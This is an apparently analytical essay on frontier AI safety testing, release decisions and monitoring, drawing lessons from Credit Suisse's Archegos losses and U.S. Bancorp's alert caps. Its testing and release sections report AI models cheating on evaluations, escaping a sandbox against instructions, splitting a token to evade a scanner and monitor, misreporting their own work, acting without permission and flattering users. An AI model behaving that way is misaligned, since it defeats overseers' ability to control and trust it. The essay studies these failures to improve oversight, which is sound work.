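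A representative of the Preparedness team accepted that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that they would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. This was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. But the company's internal safety advisers had little time to study the results, and the representative said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

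In April 2025, eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, with fewer resources than before. They linked the shorter testing to competition, according to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

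Some of the complaints were about the quality of the tests. People said that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, and that it had run its most demanding misuse test only on older models. In that test, the developer trains the model further on specialist material, such as biology, to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result from this test only for the older GPT-4o.

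OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. It added that no general standard required the extra-training test and that the company documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published dates partly support the eight sources. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had with new models. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The testers here are METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

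| Model | Launch | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
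| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures don't show a steady decline, because METR's time with OpenAI's models was very short in early 2025 and then got longer. The contrast with GPT-4 is also less certain, because the six months covered a whole project and OpenAI did not state how long each expert had access to the model. Outside red-teamers began testing versions of GPT-4o in early March, more than two months before its launch. AISI's time with Anthropic's models did fall sharply between November 2025 and February 2026. None of the tests in the table lasted 20 business days, the length now considered appropriate for most of them under the EU's code of practice.

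Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, also looked at Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried report of no problems would have been.

Some other developers give outside testers longer, while others don't mention outside testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the longest continuous access each company gave an outside tester before release. It was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. The institute found no mention of outside safety testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name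 their testers, so the public can't ask them whether they had enough time.

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were again getting days instead of weeks to test models. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found no public explanation. Restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations limited the risk, but Mythos 5 had the same restriction and AISI had still tested it. Mythos 5.1 also shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, went to both AISI and Apollo for testing, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

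### Testing the version that people will use

In six hours of expert red-teaming, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets the model to comply with forbidden requests in general. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The fix may well have worked, but another six hours of testing by AISI would have given good evidence either way and cost little compared with the rest of the launch.

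A developer can check its claim that a checkpoint is nearly identical to the final model by running a random sample of the tests on both. If the results match, the developer saves most of the cost of repeating every test. If they differ, it has to repeat the rest on the final model.

Testing the right version of a model doesn't guarantee a usable result. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version that had its safeguards removed. METR (2026) wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more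 than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR would probably have gained more from tasks that were harder to cheat on than from a few extra days.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the model's launch in May. Documents for several more releases in 2025 were late or missing, although the companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on their models' risks.

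Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. A longer report appeared in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model.

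OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider it a "frontier model", as its other models did better on many tests. That is a reasonable argument that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to pose new dangers, but a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop.

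xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The card that xAI later published is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch, and its contents mattered. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% to 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. When xAI gave it harmful tasks to carry out as an agent, it carried out 14% of them. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, but for six weeks the public had no published results from which to judge whether the model needed them.

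Hendrycks's statement shows why a missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. The company may have run them and not written them up, or disliked the results, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026 without publishing safety tests for that model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv was willing to bet that OpenAI had tested it less thoroughly than the related GPT-5.4 Thinking, but thought a catastrophe highly unlikely.

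Some companies have since improved. xAI published a *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) and a *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026). Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 ran to more than 200 pages (Workroom Productions, 2026). Length is only a rough guide to quality, but a longer card usually gives outsiders more to check.

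### How much a clean result proves

A model that never fails in many runs of a test could still have a failure rate above zero, because a limited number of runs can miss a rare failure. A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result.

If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

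| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures a day at one million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

A developer that cuts a test from 3,000 trials to 300 can still report "no failures found", but the highest failure rate consistent with that result is ten times as high. The system card therefore has to give the number of trials. The figures on the right are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower.

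Small tests can also miss fairly common failures. When AISI tested Mythos 5 and other models for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, it recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, about 8%, a test of 20 runs would have had an 18% chance (0.918²⁰) of recording none.

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and the grader recognises every failure. A developer that writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 trials, but if the model treats every version of a question alike, the result supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 10%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles.

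The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose that all 3,000 trials are short conversations, but 5% of real uses are long tasks on which the model fails one time in ten. With a million uses a day, those tasks produce 5,000 failures a day, five times the supposed maximum. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that any prediction from a sample of tests depends on assumptions about how errors are distributed, and nobody can verify those assumptions by testing everything. Tests can also be harder than real use. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

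Testing is harder when models recognise that they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave when it didn't think anyone was watching. A few days after publishing its Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

For deliberate attacks, hours of effort are a better measure than trials, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random and will reuse one that works. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours (CMOtech UK). If such discoveries occur at a constant rate, the same rule puts that rate below about one in 333 hours. That is a much better result than AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5, although an hour of AISI's work may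 achieve as much as several hours of an average bounty hunter's. But if attackers spend 100,000 hours on the model, the result is compatible with as many as 300 discoveries. Anthropic said that no system was likely to stop every attempt indefinitely.

### Faster tests and failures that appear only in use

OpenAI's point about automation is a good one. Software can run thousands of trials at once, so a developer with enough computing power can do more testing in a week than it once did in months. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work also partly meet the condition that tests resemble real use.

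The number of days is a poor measure of testing by itself. A shorter test should be judged, like any other cut, by whether it still finds as much. Automation helps least where people need time to understand an unfamiliar model, or where the task itself is long. With 300 copies of a model running at once, 3,000 one-day tasks take ten days, but no amount of computing power can finish a one-week task in an afternoon.

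OpenAI encountered this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when a limited group of staff used the model. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest rules called for posting them on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then got out and posted the results on GitHub.

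In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents and improved the model and its monitoring. It then recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks. The company gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

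OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything and that developers should therefore begin with limited, monitored use. The incidents support this conclusion but do little to justify spending less on tests. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers, and the existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. A test that stops after 20 minutes can't reveal an escape that takes an hour. As models work for longer, tests have to run longer too, so the same number of trials will cost more and the old budget will no longer be enough.

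Limited use inside the company also carries risks. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should examine models earlier because a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, and then restricted access for a period.

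## Deciding whether to release

Once the test results are in, someone has to decide whether they are good enough to release the model. By then the company has usually set a launch date, and each week of delay costs money. A company can test a model well and still launch it despite what the tests found, so how it makes this decision matters as much as the testing.

### What a sound decision needs

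Suppose a developer is about to launch an AI agent for office work. Before testing starts, it sets a written limit for the final model, which may take an unauthorised action in at most ten of 10,000 simulated tasks. The developer names the head of safety as the person who can refuse the launch. People whose pay doesn't depend on the launch run the test and report the result. If the developer launches a model that exceeds the limit, it records who allowed this, why, and when the exception ends.

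The model then takes 14 unauthorised actions three days before the launch. Each of these arrangements can now fail while formally remaining in force.

The simplest way around the condition is to run the test again. If the true rate is 14 in 10,000, the model has about an 18% chance of recording ten or fewer in any single run, and about a 62% chance of passing at least once in five more runs. The developer can then report a pass without having changed the model. To prevent this, the condition has to specify how many runs count, and it should require a change to the model before any retest. Managers may also switch to an easier test, or decide that four of the 14 actions were harmless.

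The head of safety may keep the power to refuse a release but learn the results of the safety checks only the evening before, when refusing means a public cancellation. The product team may offer to present the evidence, to save time, and put the failures in an appendix. The company may grant an exception for a failure "to be fixed in the next update" without setting a date, and the next team will cite that exception as a precedent.

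Some exceptions are reasonable, because a condition set months earlier can turn out to be badly chosen. But without a record, nobody can count the exceptions or check later whether they were justified.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. This was a credit-risk failure, not a money-laundering one, in which the bank had taken on too much risk with one client and held too little collateral against it. Credit Suisse had written limits, a separate risk department and a committee for difficult cases, and for a year it repeatedly had to decide whether to let the client carry on. One might expect a bank to guard against such losses much more carefully than against money laundering, because the money it stands to lose is its own.

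Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul Weiss to investigate. The firm's lawyers held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. In the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), they found no fraud or ill intent among the staff and no lack of warnings, writing that the Archegos risks "were identified and were conspicuous."

Archegos invested Bill Hwang's fortune, and by 2020 it was betting heavily on a few shares. It did so largely through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client deposits a sum called margin as security. In 2019, after Archegos pointed out that another bank required less margin, Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on the swaps from an average of 20% of the position's value to 7.5%. Credit Suisse kept the right to demand more at three days' notice,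 but the investigators concluded that it never intended to use it, for fear of alienating the client.

The risk department had set two main limits for Archegos. Potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank was likely to lose if Archegos defaulted, could not exceed $20 million. The loss in a simulated market crash could not exceed $250 million.

| Date | Risk from Archegos | The bank's response |
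|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than ten times the limit | Risk staff asked whether the margin was adequate; the business said it was comfortable |
| July and August 2020 | Simulated crash loss of about $800 million | Switched to a milder simulation, in which shares in developed markets fell 20% instead of 30% |
| September 2020 | Nearly twice the limit even in the milder simulation | A committee discussed the client and set no deadline |
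| December 2020 | Still over both limits | Moved the swaps to a subsidiary that tolerated larger losses, as part of a wider reorganisation |
| January and February 2021 | Credit rating downgraded | Raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |

Archegos did add some trades meant to offset its bets, but most of the bank's responses changed the measurement or the limit without reducing the risk. Staff had one reasonable excuse, which was that they distrusted the figures for potential exposure after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020. But they considered the crash simulation more useful, and Archegos exceeded the limit for that too. Breaches had also become ordinary. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches in this area of credit risk. Market movements had caused 824 of them, and those had been open for 100 days on average.

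The bank created the committee because another hedge fund, Malachite, had defaulted in March 2020. The default cost the bank $214 million, about 31 times the $6.9 million it had ever earned from Malachite. The committee was supposed to compare each client's risk with the revenue that client brought in. It first discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not discuss it again for more than five months.

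On 8 March 2021 the committee decided to ask Archegos for another $250 million of margin if talks about a new arrangement had made no progress by the middle of the following week. The arrangement the bank had already proposed would have required about $1.3 billion at once. None of the committee's members could later recall where the $250 million figure came from, and the bank never collected the money. Instead, between 11 and 19 March, it paid out $2.4 billion that Archegos had on deposit beyond the required margin. Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of the client before 24 March.

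Responsibility was equally unclear in the business itself. Neither of its two joint heads believed he was in charge of American swap clients. A committee and two managers had the authority to stop Archegos, but none of them saw that as their job.

### Nine risk staff, then eight

Years of cost-cutting had weakened the staff who watched these limits, although their number had barely changed. The American team that managed risk within the business had nine people in January 2017: two managing directors, four directors and three vice-presidents. Four years later it had eight, including one managing director, one vice-president and two associates, the most junior rank. The managing director, who took over after his predecessor died in an accident, had come from sales and had never held a risk job. He had looked after Archegos as a client for several years and remained its main contact.

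The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in an earlier client services job. In the separate risk department, 37 of the 94 managing directors employed in 2019 had left by the end of March 2021. One of that department's analysts wrote in September 2020 that everyone he would trust to "have a backbone" with salespeople was gone from the business's risk team.

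More staff might not have prevented the loss. That analyst and his supervisor raised the alarm, and senior managers had enough information to act but did not resolve the problem. The bank mainly lacked people with enough authority to insist on action. A software fix costing about $150,000, which the business never funded, might not have prevented the loss either. It would have raised the margin as share prices rose, but Archegos would have had to agree to it, and by then it was cancelling calls about paying more.

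A bank that commissions a report on itself has an interest in what the report leaves out. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* criticised Credit Suisse's report for omitting a US rule that requires a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. The bank's finance chief also ran the two subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades. This matters when judging who at the top should have known. But it barely weakens the report's account of the breaches, which embarrassed the bank and which Credit Suisse's *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021) acknowledged.

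Afterwards the bank began to introduce a rule that larger breaches of its limits on potential exposure go to the executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if they are not resolved within five days. The business must also tell that committee's chair about any attempt to overturn a decision by the risk department. Under the five-day rule, the Archegos breaches would have reached the board in spring 2020.

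### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

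OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved the update. The automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. But some of the experts who tried each model by hand before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

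Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged the results using the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added to the update's training signals. In effect, OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested whether it did, so a flattering model would pass because it flattered users.

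OpenAI had no written release condition that covered sycophancy. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues, but none of its release tests measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mainly to track progress. So the experts had only an impression to justify stopping a launch, and they had not named sycophancy as the fault. Some were more concerned about tone and style.

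OpenAI could have treated the doubt as a reason to investigate, although impressions can be wrong and a company that stopped for every one would launch very little. It had released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, so an extra week of investigation for each would have added only five weeks of delay in total. OpenAI does not blame a deadline for the decision, and the case is better evidence of missing conditions than of cost pressure.

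OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' judgements and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Ten days before that update, OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets conditions for releasing models with dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards also had to remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision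 since October 2024.

A serious argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, stricter safeguards on an equally capable one may inconvenience honest users and protect hardly anyone. But the clause can also let a company weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 95% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through five times as many requests as before. A third company could then cite both of them to justify weakening its own safeguards. Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margin after hearing a similar argument about a competitor's terms.

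The company that wants to launch also decides whether the exception applies. It has to announce any adjustment, which helps because outsiders can then dispute it. Requiring an independent reviewer to agree that the risks have changed would be a stronger safeguard.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take. In place of the old commitment, the company promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

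Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slower to act than it hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping by itself would not have helped anyone.

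Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told the magazine that he found the change understandable and welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

The Archegos case supports arguments both for and against dropping fixed limits. A limit that a company will not enforce does harm, because people get used to breaching it, so Anthropic had reason to withdraw a promise it no longer expected to keep. But a fixed limit shows how far a company has departed from it. Investigators could reconstruct Credit Suisse's failure because the bank had written down its limits of $20 million and $250 million. Under Anthropic's new policy, outsiders have to judge whether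 a risk report is persuasive, which is harder than checking whether the company exceeded a limit.

### Models that OpenAI held back

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman wanted more time to check high-risk areas. The research executive Aidan Clark wrote that "this one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in early August, about three weeks later than planned. The company had restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall a model from other people's computers, so the conditions for releasing downloadable models should be stricter.

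A year later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. OpenAI expanded its tests, and later that month it paused some model work. It released Astra on 3 September, confirming the critical rating and describing stronger protections in its *Safety overview* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and the strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted to trusted testers.

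OpenAI had planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but never released it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Zeff's word, "scrapping", fits better than "delay", the description in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), because the next Astra model that OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

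OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 deception was one of its two reasons for cancelling a flagship model that was better at its work. This is good evidence that the company had made deception a real condition for release, as it promised after the GPT-4o update. However, cancelling was easier than usual that week, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Cancelling a model at a quieter time, with a rival's launch approaching, would be stronger evidence.

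In November OpenAI described a more formal procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case requires the people who want to launch a model to show why it is safe, whereas with GPT-4o the doubters needed a reason to stop the launch.

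Other industries have long used safety cases, and companies there have also reduced them to a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI developer can reduce this danger by having someone outside the launch team try to refute the case, and by recording that person's objections and the team's answers.

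### What the delays cost

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), seven weeks after announcing that it had cancelled GPT-6.1. The cancelled model had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI also released two cheaper models.

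OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $40 billion, or some $5.4 billion over seven weeks. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 5%, an arbitrary but fairly generous guess for such a short period, withholding it cost roughly $270 million. The company also lost some of its spending on the model's development, though it could presumably reuse part of the work. Customers who waited were probably not much worse off, since by OpenAI's own figures the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost.

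Early testers of the replacement complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Such late changes can be worthwhile if the developer repeats the important tests afterwards.

Competitors can take advantage of a delay. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that this could put the two companies on different release schedules.

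By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. If it produced one every two months, its researchers would lack the newest model for almost a quarter of the time, but would still have the previous one.

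The February policy did not require this delay, so a company can evidently hold back without a binding rule. But outsiders could not have demanded the delay, and they have no agreed criterion for judging whether training should resume in January.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly one day for every 17 that Anthropic waits. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other developers have not agreed to wait.

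The estimate covers only part of the question, since Amodei's stated purpose was to improve protections as well as to slow progress. Six weeks could help if Anthropic used them to close a serious security gap, but could be largely wasted if its safety staff carried on as before. Anthropic could show how it used the time by publishing a list of the faults it plans to fix before January and, when training starts, reporting which ones it has fixed.

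## Monitoring a system in use

Once people start using a model, the developer has to find a few harmful sessions among millions of ordinary ones, and its staff can read only the small fraction that the monitoring software flags. U.S. Bancorp's settlement describes in unusual detail how a company can shrink that fraction to match the number of staff it is willing to pay for.

### How activity becomes alerts

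Three choices determine the cost of generating and reviewing alerts: which activity the software covers, how high a session must score to raise an alert, and how many alerts the staff can review.

Suppose an AI assistant handles ten million sessions a month. The monitoring software covers 90% of them and flags one in 5,000 of those, producing 1,800 alerts. At 20 minutes each, the alerts take 600 hours to review. A reviewer has perhaps 130 hours a month for cases after meetings, training and holidays, so the company needs about five reviewers.

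A manager who wants to halve the reviewing work can do so in several ways:

| Cut | Share of findings lost | What staff can reconstruct later |
|---|---|---|
| Cover 45% of sessions instead of 90% | About half, if harm is equally common in both halves | Nothing about the uncovered sessions, unless the company kept them |
| Raise the threshold until alerts halve | Less than half, if higher scores are more often harmful | A lot, because sessions below the threshold still have scores |
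| Review only half of the alerts | Half if staff pick at random, less if they start with the highest scores | A lot, because the unread alerts remain in the backlog |

Each cut saves 300 hours. Raising the score threshold for review usually does the least damage, provided the scores are good. A cap on the number of reviews has the same effect if staff always review the highest scores first and activity stays level. If activity grows, a fixed cap works like a threshold that rises every month.

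Losses at each stage also compound. If the software covers 90% of harmful sessions and scores 70% of those above the threshold, and staff review 80% of the resulting alerts, they see only about half of the harmful sessions (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). None of these figures looks alarming alone, and a different manager may be responsible for each.

### U.S. Bancorp's alert caps

In 2004 U.S. Bancorp's bank, later the fifth largest in the United States, began using a monitoring system called SearchSpace. One of the system's tools scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. According to the Department of Justice, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a certain level of risk. The software's vendor had recommended the setting, so the cap may not have started as a way to save money.

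As the bank grew, it lowered the cap from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In its memos, it usually explained that investigators should concentrate on its scenarios, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. Moving people from a weaker tool to a stronger one can be a real saving, but the bank had only 22 scenarios, and it also capped the six that usually raised the most alerts.

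For much of this period, the bank employed 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets, it employed 32. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors kept hiring them away. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

The shortage was most obvious in wire transfers. In June 2013 the monitoring software flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly counting some more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. The bank could not have reviewed them all, because even at 20 minutes each the reviews would have taken 19,000 hours, a month's work for almost 150 people. Most of the customers probably had ordinary reasons to send money. A list that long needs better rules to shorten it and a sound method for choosing whom to review first. The bank had no written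 procedure for that choice until the OCC, its regulator, asked about it in April 2014.

Another rule stopped the scenarios from raising a new alert on any account that had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a report. Such a rule spares investigators from reading about the same customer every week, but a 2013 review of only three scenarios found that this one had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that FinCEN calls "productive". An AI company would make the same mistake if it muted alerts on a user for three months after a single review of the account.

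The bank's software also did not monitor people who had no account, even though from May 2009 anyone could walk into a branch and send money through Western Union. In 2012 the branches handled 1.1 million of these transfers, worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Employees could report a suspicious sender on a paper form, but until June 2013 nobody investigated the forms that raised concerns about money laundering.

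### What the staff reported

As early as 2005, employees wrote in notes that the limits on alerts were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In December 2009 the bank's AML officer wrote to the chief compliance officer asking for a meeting about more staff. Compared with 2007, he expected that year's suspicious activity reports to be up 47% and inquiries from law enforcement to be up 123%, while staff numbers had risen by 15.6%. That works out at about 27% more reports and 93% more inquiries per employee.

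The chief compliance officer did not answer. The AML officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. In July 2010, employees proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands, partly so that the bank would review the accounts of customers under grand jury investigation. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The AML officer, who had already asked for more staff twice, turned down this useful check because he said it was not practical until he had people to work on the alerts.

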